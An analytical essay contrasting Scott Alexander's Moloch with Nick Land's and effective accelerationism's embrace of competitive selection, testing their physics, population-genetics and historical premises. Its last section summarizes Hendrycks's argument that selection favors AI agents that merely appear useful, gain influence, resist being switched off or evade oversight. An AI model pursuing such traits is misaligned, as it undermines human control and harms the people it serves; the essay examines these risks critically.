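# The accelerationist reversal of Moloch: competitive selection as the source of progress

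## What Alexander, Land and the effective accelerationists claim

Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Allen Ginsberg borrowed the name in his poem "Howl" (1956) for the machinery of modern civilization. In *Meditations on Moloch* (July 2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used it more narrowly, for competition in which each party must sacrifice something it values or lose to those who do.

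Accelerationism is a family of views whose supporters want technology and capitalism to develop faster. The British philosopher Nick Land is its best-known theorist. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its supporters want technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible through open competition. Land and the e/acc writers describe much the same process as Alexander but draw the opposite conclusion. The accelerationist reversal of Moloch is their claim that selection (the process by which variants that survive, copy themselves or attract resources become more common) produced life, intelligence and wealth, and that people should stop holding it back.

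### The trap and the Gardener

Alexander asks why people keep going with arrangements that all of them hate. His explanation is the multipolar trap, in which many competitors each make their own best move and all end up worse off. Firms, countries or animals compete for something, and a chance comes up to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance get ahead, and the others copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up roughly where they stood relative to their rivals, but without the thing they gave up. The process repeats when the next chance comes along.

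Alexander's basic example is a colony of rats on an island. At first there is plenty of food, and the rats spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to forage loses slightly fewer of its young. Suppose the sect starts as 1 percent of the population and its members leave 5 percent more surviving offspring per generation than the other rats. They become a majority after about a hundred generations and more than 99 percent after two hundred. No rat has to dislike art for this to happen. Biologists call the rate at which a variant multiplies relative to others its fitness, which is not a measure of the variant's worth to anyone.

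If competition were unchecked, human beings would already live at bare subsistence. Alexander names four things that keep them above it. The first is spare resources. When a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it live well until their numbers catch up, and he thinks people today live in such an interval. The second is physical limits, since a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. The third is competition that still serves the people it affects. An Ethiopian coffee plantation, however desperate its fight with its rivals, has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander counts using competition to serve customers and voters among civilization's greatest advances. The fourth is coordination, by which he mostly means agreements backed by some enforcement, from national laws to students shunning a cheat.

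Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints on competition. Stimulants and tracking devices loosen the physical limits on exploitation, and robots remove them. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves until they had used up any surplus. A plantation that buys coffee-picking robots no longer has to please Ethiopian workers, and once machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, people have no labor to sell and little money to spend. He is less sure about coordination, because the internet also helps people organize. But coordination works only when the coordinators have most of the force on their side, and a superintelligence would have more force than everyone else combined.

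Alexander sees this ending in one of two ways. A single superintelligence might pursue some arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and consume everything else for it; that scenario comes from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Or, in a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, huge numbers of emulated human minds might compete by copying and editing themselves until they had edited out love, art and perhaps consciousness. (Hanson does not consider this a nightmare, as Alexander admits.)

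Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that optimizes for human values and is so far ahead of its rivals that it can permanently suppress competition. It would be a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with lasting control over its whole domain and so without outside competitors. The paper-clip maker would also be a singleton, and differs from the Gardener only in its goal. If the builders get the goal wrong, nothing remains that could correct it. Someone could accept Alexander's whole diagnosis and still reject his remedy because of that risk.

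### Gnon, and why Alexander will not obey it

Neoreaction, an online political movement hostile to democracy and egalitarianism, calls these forces Gnon, a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God". The name stands for the impersonal constraints of reality, which harm whoever ignores them. Land, as Alexander presents him, advises complying with them. On this view, a society that diverts resources to people who could never survive on their own, or lets cultural decay undermine the state, is denying cause and effect and will decline as a result.

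Alexander agrees that the constraints are real and that nobody designed them. He also takes seriously the conservative argument that institutions which survived a long competition are probably good for something. But he objects to treating survival as a reason for allegiance. Evolution produced wasps that lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the young then eat from the inside, regardless of the harm to the caterpillars. Similarly, he reasons, if patriarchy made societies stronger, competition would have spread it regardless of its effects on women. Compliance also offers little protection, because the next round of competition may destroy those who comply as readily as anyone else.

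Another neoreactionary, Warg Franklin, wanted to tame the constraints instead. The blog post *Notes From Moloch* quotes him as writing that "the project of civilization is to capture Gnon", if necessary only inside "a small walled garden". Alexander admired this idea enormously but thought it hopeless, because people outside the wall would keep competing, and those inside would have to compete too, be outcompeted, or spend more and more on the wall. His own Gardener therefore has to cover the whole universe. Until one exists, he would placate Gnon just enough to avoid starvation and invasion.

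Alexander says that Land got 99.9 percent of the way to the truth but missed the last turn, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent winner need not care about anything people care about.

### Land: everything of value came from hell

Land made his case in posts on his blog *Xenosystems*, mostly between 2013 and 2016. In "Hell-Baked" he accepts the label Social Darwinist and defines it as "the proposition that Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us", meaning that people cannot step outside selection to manage it. He concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", because intelligence and every other capacity that people prize came out of an immense slaughter of the less fit. In his view, mercy merely relaxes selection pressure, which leads to degeneration.

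This is at least arguable as history, but it needs a further premise to work as advice, because a person can owe their existence to a war without having any reason to start another. Land supplies that premise by giving up human welfare as the standard. In "Monkey Business" he describes modernity as a reversal of means and ends, in which tools that people made for their own purposes come to dominate society and the growth of the tools becomes the purpose. In "Romantic Delusion" he calls organizing society around human needs "a degraded perversion". *A Primer on Neo-Reaction*, a review of his collected posts in First Things, describes Land's capitalism as an autonomous, inhuman force with its own logic. It also covers his post on "IQ shredders", cities that attract clever people and then depress their birth rates. As a solution, Land entertains converting humanity into "auto-intelligenic robotized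 capital" as fast as possible. According to the review, he acknowledges that this is antihuman.

Land makes the same argument more academically in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, where he returns to Marx's speech in favor of free trade. Marx supported free trade because he thought it would hasten the revolution. Land keeps the idea of acceleration without the goal of revolution. Capital, he writes, "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly" than any outside movement could, and creative destruction "is the whole of it".

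Land wants fragmentation rather than Alexander's single Gardener. He values what he calls exit, the option of leaving a society to live under different institutions, and treats selection among the fragments as an alternative to coordination.

Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic written to be read aloud, argues that politeness toward Land's position amounts to complicity because the position "immunizes itself against reasons". The complaint is fair against anyone who makes winning the only test, since no outcome could then count against the process. But Land also has a separate argument about what intelligence does to goals, and his case depends on it far more than on the imagery of hell.

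### The e/acc *Notes*

Effective accelerationism adopted much of this picture but made it optimistic. Its basic text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), is a list of points by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who describe it as quickly put together. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. According to the magazine, Verdon and others in the movement hold that advancing technology "at nearly any cost" is the only ethically justifiable course.

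Jezos and bayeslord begin with physics. They argue that the universe favors arrangements of matter, such as life, that capture free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy. Copies capture more energy than a single organism does, so life replicates and evolves. Intelligence is a faster form of adaptation, because it lets an organism find resources within its own lifetime, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. Individuals form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources, and capitalism moves resources toward the ones most useful to civilization. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, and they advise letting this system adapt freely and speeding it up.

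The authors credit Land in a footnote for the idea of capitalism as intelligence, but they take more from him than that. They call the limit of the process the "technocapital singularity", and "technocapital" is a word from Land's writing of the 1990s. In another footnote, they imagine an archipelago of "network states", communities founded online that compete for members and capital until a few workable kinds of government emerge. This is close to Land's idea of exit.

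Alexander wrote partly against Land, so their disagreement is explicit. The *Notes* do not mention Moloch, Alexander or the multipolar trap, so the reversal is an interpretation of e/acc's position. It is supported by the similarity between the two accounts, which both describe competitors under pressure, with resources flowing to whoever best uses them to get more. The difference is that Jezos and bayeslord never mention anything the competitors had to give up. They could answer that they mean a healthier kind of competition, but Alexander already allows for that in his coffee plantation example and asks how long it lasts.

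In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a version of these ideas to a much larger audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" to describe technology and markets working together, and lists Land, Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". He says that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. Unlike Land, he also says that the machine works for human beings.

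### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the argument in steps. Put together from their texts, it has five premises, the last of which doubles as the practical conclusion:

1. Physics favors systems that capture more energy.
2. Competition built life, intelligence and wealth.
3. Markets search better than planners.
4. What wins will be worth having.
5. So we should speed the process up.

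The physics comes from e/acc, which relies on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, that matter driven by an external energy source can settle into forms that absorb and dissipate energy well. Land's "Hell-Baked" argues from natural selection alone, so refuting the physics would weaken Verdon's argument but not Land's. Alexander and the accelerationists are closest on the historical premise, about what competition built, most of which Alexander grants.

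Jezos and bayeslord give several reasons why markets are better than central planning. They argue that planners use simple models of a chaotic system, and that their information is incomplete and gets worse as it moves up the hierarchy. In their view, if the people at the top are corrupt, the whole structure fails with them. Planners also tend to suppress variety to make society easier to control, and they cite a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher to argue that a population without variety stops adapting. Even if all this is right, it shows that markets are good at finding things, but not which things they will find. A market that searches well would also sooner find harmful methods, such as the pesticide in one of Alexander's variations on the coffee plantation, which raises the growers' yield and makes customers ill without their knowledge.

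The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, that what wins will be worth having. It is the only one of the first four that concerns value, and the *Notes* give it the least support. They speak of "having faith" in the process and of following the "will of the universe". One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Defenders can answer that a tumor that kills its host is a poor long-run competitor, but they are then judging the process by its outcomes instead of deferring to the universe.

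It is not obvious why anyone has to campaign to speed up the future that e/acc wants if physics already favors it. Regulators could prevent that future only if the physical bias toward it is weak on the timescales that matter to people. Jezos and bayeslord say only that they want to help the process along as well as acknowledge it.

### Benefits for people, or successors to people

"Worth having" can mean worth having for human beings, as it does in Andreessen's version of the claim. His evidence is cheaper goods, longer lives and higher wages, the same evidence given for markets generally. This version requires competition to keep serving human wants even when machines can do all the work, and Alexander expects automation to break that restraint. A commenter defending e/acc beneath the post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* described the disagreement in nearly these terms, as whether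 one believes that markets have an "inherently aligning" effect.

It can also mean that the winners will be valuable in themselves, whether or not any people are left. Land holds this view without apology, and the *Notes* contain much of it. They claim no particular allegiance to biological life and describe parts of the movement, including Jezos, as post-humanist. They argue that a species afraid of its own evolutionary offshoots would have prevented humanity from appearing. Unlike Land's posts, the *Notes* require the successors to be conscious, and they expect them to be, arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. The commenter who defended e/acc likewise reports that Jezos does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a reason to hope AI will not kill everyone, but it supports his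 prediction only if selection favors what is valuable.

Alexander also has an answer for readers who would welcome such successors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that they could give the successors almost the entire accessible universe and still keep one small part for humanity. Alexander argues that competition cannot produce this compromise. In his island example, the rats that take over leave no land for the rats that paint.

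Accelerationists move easily between the two versions, sometimes within a page, but evidence for one does little to support the other. Two centuries of rising incomes show that markets have served people who had labor to sell and money to spend, but they are not evidence about whether a machine civilization without people would be good. Similarly, a law of physics that favored energy capture would not give human beings any special place in what came next.

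## What physics and population genetics show

The premise about physics is the most ambitious of the five. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that turn more free energy into entropy. They rely on results about the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium, and later on a theorem from population genetics. Most of these results are sound, but they do not show that high-entropy futures are the most likely, or that the winners of a competition make anyone better off.

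### The Crooks relation

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of particles fit what an observer can see of a system, and it rises when concentrated energy spreads out as heat. Dividing it by Boltzmann's constant turns it into a pure number. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived a relation between the entropy that a process produces and the odds of seeing the same process run backward:

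P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(entropy produced)

The forward probability is the chance that a system in a given starting state follows a particular path. The reverse probability is the chance that it retraces the path from the other end, with every particle's velocity flipped and any outside force played backward. If the path produces 5 units of entropy, the forward run is about 148 times as likely as the reverse, and at 10 units it is about 22,000 times as likely. This is presumably the exponential that the *Notes* refer to.

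The relation compares a path only with its own reversal. Suppose a system can take path A, which produces 5 units of entropy, or path B, which produces 10. A could have a probability of 50 percent and B a probability of 0.1 percent, as long as the reversal of A has a probability of about 1 in 300 and the reversal of B about 1 in 22 million. A would then be 500 times as likely as B while producing half the entropy. Other probabilities, also consistent with the relation, would make B likelier than A.

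### The minimum cost of making a copy

Jeremy England applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. In a short interval, a replicator makes a copy with a probability proportional to its growth rate, and the new copy falls back into its ingredients with a probability proportional to its decay rate. Treating the copying as the forward process and the falling apart as the reverse gives England's bound:

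entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(growth rate / decay rate)

It is an inequality because many different microscopic paths lead from one replicator to two, and the bound averages over them.

*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) uses the example of an RNA molecule evolved in the laboratory, which doubles in about an hour and has a half-life of about four years. From the logarithm of the ratio between these times, roughly 35,000, England calculates that replication must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The reaction releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, so the same calculation gives it a minimum of 16, more than the reaction can supply. England connects this with the older hypothesis that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

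The inequality sets a minimum for how much heat a molecule gives off, but it doesn't favor giving off more. The RNA molecule has to give off at least 7 kilocalories, but the inequality doesn't make a molecule that gives off 20 more common than one that gives off 8. England admired the bacterium *E. coli* for how little heat it wastes. His preprint estimated that a dividing cell gives off less than three times the minimum, and the published version put the figure at just under six times. As MIT News reported, bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law of thermodynamics.

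A review, *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), reads the bound in a way that fits the *Notes* better. Rearranged, the bound gives a maximum growth rate that rises with dissipation (the entropy or heat that a process gives off), so a replicator that dissipates more could grow faster. Its chemistry determines whether it does, since a cell can also waste energy without growing.

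In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, the physicist Artemy Kolchinsky (2024) argues that England's bound does not even limit growth and decay rates. In England's derivation, decay means that a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it was made from. But a replicator that speeds up copying must also speed up this reversal. In the simplest case, the reversal happens when two replicators meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population, and there is no fixed decay rate per replicator to put into the formula. Real replicators usually break down into something else, through a separate reaction with its own thermodynamics. England's four-year half-life for RNA comes from a reaction with water that does not restore the ingredients. The true reversal can take as little as a minute per RNA unit when a by-product of the copying is plentiful.

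For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky uses the bacteria's actual death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and gets a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimates that a division actually produces 330 billion. Kolchinsky does not dispute the underlying physics, but a minimum that low rules out almost nothing a bacterium might do.

### When dissipation affects the outcome

The *Notes* need a comparison between two forward paths, and Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, do make one. They consider a system that could end up in either of two states and ask which is likelier. Four things matter:

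- how many microscopic arrangements each state includes
- how easily the system can move between its starting point and each state
- how much heat it gives off on the way, on average
- how much that heat varies from one run to the next, which counts against a state.

The core idea of dissipative adaptation is that, if the two states are equally large and equally accessible, the system is more likely to end up in the one it reaches with reliably higher dissipation. Intuitively, energy from outside lifts the system over a barrier, and once that energy has escaped as heat, it can no longer lift the system back. The argument does not require anything in the system to copy itself.

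In the simplest model, a particle starts in the middle of three wells, with equally high barriers on both sides. An outside force makes the left well and the left barrier rise and fall together. Hops to the left happen mostly while the left barrier is low, and because the left well is low then too, they give off heat. Hops to the right give off none. The path that dissipates more heat is therefore the more likely one in this model. If the barriers are ten times the thermal energy, the particle is about 27 times as likely to go left as right over a full cycle.

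However, Perunov and colleagues designed the model so that the particle returns equally easily from either side. If we raise the left barrier by another five units and change nothing else, a hop to the left still gives off as much heat as before. But the particle is now about five times as likely to go right, where it gives off no heat.

Barriers matter in the same way outside toy models. Burning a library book would produce a lot of entropy, and the oxygen needed is all around it. The book can still last for centuries, because at room temperature almost none of its molecules have enough energy to start the reaction. Thermodynamics gives the direction of a change and the energy available from it, but the speed depends on the barriers, which chemists study as kinetics. A regulation that slows a technology down therefore breaks no law of thermodynamics, and accelerationists have to argue on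 other grounds that it is a mistake. Life also depends on slowing things down. A flame turns sugar into carbon dioxide and water within seconds, while a cell does it in many small steps and captures some of the energy at each one.

Christian Maes's *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) turns this into a general thesis about driven systems. Maes uses "frenesy" for how busy a system is regardless of direction, including how often it jumps between states and how long it stays in each. His example is a flute, where the player's breath supplies the energy but the pipe's length and open holes determine the note. In his view, dissipation makes new structures possible and frenesy selects among them. He presents this as a proposal and admits it is unclear how to define frenesy for large numbers of interacting particles. Still, the garden hoses, spinning tops and satellites in his essay support the narrower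 point that where a system dissipates energy can matter more than how much it dissipates.

### Tests of dissipative adaptation

Some later work supports England's idea. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) extends it to a simple quantum system and finds that the most organized state is the one reached by absorbing the most work and then giving off the most heat. In a well-known experiment, metal beads in oil under high voltage gather into branching structures that dissipate energy faster than their initial random arrangement.

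Other results go the opposite way, including some of England's own. In *Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs* (2019), Kedia, Pan, England and colleagues simulated networks of 20 particles joined by 50 springs. Each spring could rest at a short or a long length. They pushed one particle back and forth in a steady rhythm. Under a weak force the network stayed in its original arrangement, and under a strong one it never settled. Under an intermediate force, it went through many arrangements and then stopped in one that absorbed unusually little energy. An arrangement that resonates with the force keeps absorbing energy until some spring flips and the arrangement changes, so the arrangements that last are those that barely respond. When the team swapped the forces among 601 networks, the networks absorbed more energy, so each had become suited to its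 own force.

The networks did adapt, but by capturing less energy, whereas in the *Notes* matter adapts by capturing more. This result does not refute England's hypothesis, which concerns the energy a system dissipates on its way to a state, not the energy it dissipates after arriving. But it undermines the inference from his hypothesis to a future full of systems that consume ever more energy.

England's former student Pavel Chvykov developed a related theory. According to Northwestern Engineering (2021), it predicts that matter with sufficiently messy dynamics will settle into "low rattling" states, in which incoming energy causes little random motion. The researchers demonstrated this with groups of small robots that keep changing shape. *Small-amplitude synchronisation in driven Potts models* (2024) is a theoretical study of many interacting units under a constant drive. The system spends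 most of its time in the states that dissipate least, at least near the point where the units begin to move in step.

Some physicists defend a general principle of maximum entropy production, which would better support the argument in the *Notes*. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) describes the principle as hypothetical and short of precise experimental tests. It also raises the question of which system's entropy is supposed to reach a maximum. In its electrical model, evolution ends when the whole circuit, including the power source, dissipates as much as possible. But the self-organized structure inside the circuit dissipates most at an earlier stage, when total dissipation is only half its maximum. If civilization is the structure and the Sun is the power source, it is unclear whether e/acc wants to maximize civilization's dissipation or the total.

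### From a petri dish to the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, accepts the mathematics of dissipative adaptation but questions what anyone could predict with it. To predict whether a planet will develop life, one would have to calculate how many arrangements of its matter count as living and how easily chemistry could reach them. Anyone who could do that would already have the answer. The amount of dissipation does not help much either. Sunlight that falls on a patch of ground ends up as heat whether or not a tree grows there, and Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth but has no life. A dark forest does absorb more light than pale sand, but Mercury is also darker than the Earth, so accounting for absorption does not make dissipation a better predictor of life.

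The theory also applies only to systems that an outside source supplies with energy. The Sun supplies the Earth, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, which is a serious problem for a claim about what the universe favors. And if producing entropy were the aim, life would be a poor way to do it. Black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars and gas in the observable universe, and their entropy grows with the square of their mass. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calculates that dropping a quantity of nutrients into any realistic stellar black hole produces more entropy than feeding them to any number of generations of bacteria.

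The *Notes* also speak of civilizations that convert free energy into "utility", so Jezos and bayeslord could reply that they never wanted entropy for its own sake. Utility is a more attractive goal, but it is not a thermodynamic quantity and does not appear in the Crooks relation or in England's formulas. The physics supports their premise only to the extent that driven matter can organize itself and, under the right conditions, some of it will copy itself and evolve. Biologists already knew that, and it gives no reason to expect more intelligence or larger civilizations.

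### Fisher's theorem and the three firms

Selection among competitors does not depend on any of this physics. The *Notes* use Fisher's theorem to defend variety among competitors. The theorem holds that average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

In a simple example, three types of firm are equally common and have fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A type with fitness 1.1 grows by 10 percent per round. Each type also has a welfare score for its total effect on customers, workers and everyone else.

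| Type | Fitness | Share before | Share after one round | Welfare score | Reversed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 33.3% | 30.3% | 10 | 3 |
| B | 1.1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1.2 | 33.3% | 36.4% | 3 | 10 |

Mean fitness rises from 1.100 to 1.106, as the theorem predicts. Mean welfare falls from 7.00 to 6.79 with the first set of scores and rises to 7.21 with the reversed scores. After twenty rounds, type C has 83 percent of the market and mean fitness is 1.18 with either set, but mean welfare is 3.9 with the first set and 9.6 with the reversed one.

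An equation that George Price published in 1970 explains the difference. After one round, each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by mean fitness. The new mean welfare is therefore the average of fitness times welfare, divided by mean fitness. Subtracting the old mean welfare leaves

change in mean welfare = covariance of fitness and welfare / mean fitness

The covariance is positive if fitter firms tend to have higher welfare scores, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. Here it is −0.233, and dividing by 1.1 gives the fall of 0.21. Reversing the scores changes only the sign. The simple version of Fisher's theorem that the *Notes* use is the special case in which fitness replaces welfare, so the covariance becomes the variance of fitness. Fisher's own version covers only the part of the variance that offspring reliably inherit, and only the change due to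 selection in a constant environment.

This form of the equation assumes faithful copying, so a firm of type C scores the same in the next round. The full equation adds a term for the average change within firms. If every firm finds a way to cut costs that lowers its welfare score by 0.3, mean welfare falls to 6.91 even with the reversed scores, where selection favors the better firms. Alexander's multipolar traps often work like this, because firms copy a harmful practice from their rivals before the market eliminates anyone. Firms can also copy good practices, which makes the extra term positive.

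The theorem also gives little support to the case against regulation. Competition uses up the variance that the *Notes* argue for protecting. In the example, the variance in fitness falls by about 70 percent over the twenty rounds as type C takes over. Maintaining that variance requires new kinds of firm, and an antitrust law that stops type C from buying its rivals might do more for variety than leaving the market alone.

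Alexander expects the covariance between human welfare and competitive success to turn negative as technology advances, while Andreessen expects it to stay positive. Fisher's theorem does not determine the sign, so only evidence about actual competition can settle the disagreement. Land rejects human welfare as the score. If the score is competitive success itself, the covariance can never be negative, and selection always counts as an improvement, even when it favors antibiotic-resistant bacteria in a hospital.

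## What observed competition shows

Alexander and the accelerationists agree that competition produced much of what people value. They disagree about the effects of unrestrained competition, and some historical evidence supports each side.

### The case against central control

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* faults central planners for partial information, crude models, corruption at the top and hostility to variety. Jezos and bayeslord add that total surveillance would not solve the planners' problem, because they would still have to reduce a chaotic society to models a person can understand. They give no historical cases, but China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, fits every point.

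During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials had to report record harvests, so they inflated their figures, and the state then took grain that the villages could not spare. The government had people kill sparrows because they eat grain, but sparrows also eat the insects that damage crops. Officials pushed deep plowing and dense planting across the country, which left few places where anyone could show that the old methods worked better. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. From 1978, China let households farm their own plots and sell what they grew beyond a quota, and the grain harvest rose by about a third in six years. Higher state prices and more fertilizer explain part of the increase, but the rise is still strong evidence for the premise that markets search better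 than planners.

The comparison, however, is with a government that decides what everyone produces. Jezos and bayeslord extend the argument to regulation in general and to people who want to slow AI down, which is a much larger inference. A rule can require far less knowledge than central planning does, as when police enforce a speed limit without knowing where anyone is driving. The appeal to chaos also applies to technology, because if nobody can predict what a regulation will do to a complex society, nobody can predict what a powerful new technology will do to it either.

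Accelerationists can reply that markets at least correct their mistakes, since a firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt while a ministry keeps its budget. That reply is good when mistakes are small and harm the people who made them, but weaker when they harm others or when nobody can undo the damage.

### Why competition has not consumed everything

One reply to Alexander supports the accelerationists but doesn't depend on their program. Life has competed on Earth for about four billion years, and the result includes music, friendship and many lives that people are glad to have. If competition reliably destroyed everything except competitiveness, four billion years should have been enough time for it to do so. A Gardener could decay or make a fatal mistake, and no rival would be left to replace it. People who make this argument would rather test solutions on a small scale and let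 others copy the ones that work.

The long record of competition is less reassuring than it looks. Most animals die young, so it is far from clear that the average animal life has been worth living. Alexander also worries about a competitor that can do everything people do at lower cost, and people have never faced one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that real competition is rarely intense enough to destroy everything else people value. He goes through Alexander's 14 examples one by one. Coffee does not regularly contain poison, most countries spend a modest share of their income on their armies, and few employers pay as little as the law allows. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, argues that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one being competed for. Other values survive, so competition must be imperfect. In economics, perfect competition requires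 many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and complete information, and hardly any market comes close. A café on a good corner, for example, can afford comfortable chairs even if they never pay for themselves.

The first step of that deduction is too strong. Perfect competition removes firms' profits, but their customers gain from the lower prices. It pushes wages down to subsistence only if the number of workers keeps growing whenever there is a surplus to support more of them. Alexander's rats multiply this way, but humans mostly have not for the past two centuries, as richer societies have tended to have fewer children. As Alexander warns, minds that can copy themselves could recreate the rats' situation.

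Some of Mowshowitz's examples also support Alexander's argument. Coffee is safe partly because food laws and courts punish sellers who poison people. This is a form of coordination, one of the four restraints Alexander lists. Mowshowitz concedes that the everyday defenses "won't cut it against an AGI", meaning an AI at least as capable as people in all areas. He objects to people who talk as if the catastrophe had already happened.

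He also asserts that robust but imperfect competition creates all value, though he admits he has not shown this. The claim resembles the accelerationists' second premise but fits badly with their conclusion. If imperfections in competition leave room for art and comfortable chairs, making competition as intense as possible is unlikely to protect them.

### Fish farms and leaded gasoline

Alexander's essay gives a numerical example of a multipolar trap. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters it, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 if they all use one. An owner who then disconnects the filter earns $999, because this saves $300 and costs that owner only $1. The other 999 farms also lose $1 each.

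Real fishermen often escape such traps because they meet the same neighbors every week, notice who is cheating, and care what others think of them. These checks work less well when millions of people are involved and nobody can trace the harm to its source.

Leaded gasoline was a trap of that harder kind. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and it became the cheapest way to make high-octane fuel. Drivers got better engines, while the lead went into the air that everyone breathed and damaged children's brains. Health experts gave warnings in the 1920s, but a warning could not do much through the market. Drivers who paid extra for unleaded fuel still breathed everyone else's exhaust, and a refiner who gave up lead alone had higher costs than its rivals. (Competition does not deserve all the blame. The Ethyl Corporation, which General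 Motors and Standard Oil set up, dominated the supply for decades and fought hard for its product.)

The payoffs changed in the 1970s. New American cars needed catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins, and the Environmental Protection Agency began to limit lead in fuel. Between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead among Americans fell by more than a third.

The agency managed this without planning the industry. In the 1980s it set an average limit and let refiners who went below it sell their unused allowance to others, so the refiners found the cheapest ways to comply. By 1986 the limit had dropped from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. The regulators had to know that lead was harmful and how much of it a gallon contained, but not how to run a refinery. The fish farms could use the same approach. A charge of $300 a month for unfiltered waste would make the filter cheaper for every owner, and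 whoever collected it would not need to know anything about fish. The argument against central control in the *Notes* has little force against such rules.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now works on game theory and catastrophic risk, distinguishes healthy from unhealthy competition in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). She calls competition healthy if the rewards to each competitor align with the good of the whole. Her examples include the rival teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, who raced to find the Higgs boson and checked each other's results. She thinks competition is mostly a force for good, but traces climate change, deforestation and clickbait to competition with the wrong rewards.

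Competition in the Olympics can have good or bad effects. Suppose a runner thinks each of 30 opponents has a 5 percent chance of doping. The chance that at least one of them is doping is 79 percent, so an honest runner may decide the race is already unfair. Boeree and her host, Spencer Greenberg, discuss remedies such as heavier penalties, better information, a governing body, and ways for competitors to make promises that others can trust. Boeree says coordination need not be centralized, though she expects a mixture of centralized and decentralized coordination to be the most robust.

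Her definition classifies a competition by its results, so it cannot predict them. In terms of the Price equation, success and welfare have a positive covariance in healthy competition, but the definition doesn't give the conditions under which this happens. The cases suggest some of them. Coffee growers need customers and workers, who can stop buying or quit if they find out in time that the growers are harming them. Most of the people harmed by leaded gasoline had nothing they could withhold to make a refiner stop using lead.

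The LessWrong post *Moloch* adds another condition: whether competitors can trade one quality for another. Some candidate will eventually run on charm alone unless voters also insist on some substance. The post also points out that technology can give customers better information, which would help them discover the pesticide in their coffee. Alexander gives this possibility little weight.

None of this shows how competition usually turns out. A writer could accurately fill a book with famines under central planning or with poisons that markets tolerated. People remember leaded gasoline because someone eventually measured the damage and stopped it. Harms that nobody noticed are missing from the record, as are most of competition's small everyday benefits, such as slightly cheaper shoes. To make a fair estimate, researchers would need to choose a sample of markets before knowing the results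 and agree on a measure of welfare.

### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the theory of evolution directly to AI. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three. Companies, armies and private users will want different agents. Developers build new systems from the designs and data of old ones. People will copy the successful agents and drop the rest.

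Hendrycks then argues that an agent could spread by being useful, by appearing useful, by acquiring money and influence, or by being hard to switch off, perhaps because a business has come to depend on it. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to earn more. Companies that keep a person checking every decision will also lose ground to companies that don't. AI generations could be very short, so small advantages would add up quickly. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

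Like Jezos and bayeslord, Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem to argue that variety helps a population adapt, but he does not assume that adaptation is good for anyone. He argues that it may be bad even for the AIs, because selfish agents exploit generous ones and arms races waste resources on both sides. To those who would welcome AI as humanity's heir, he replies that delay would mean losing at most a few galaxies a year, which is trivial compared with the risk of ruining the whole future. That reply works only if delay makes the result safer.

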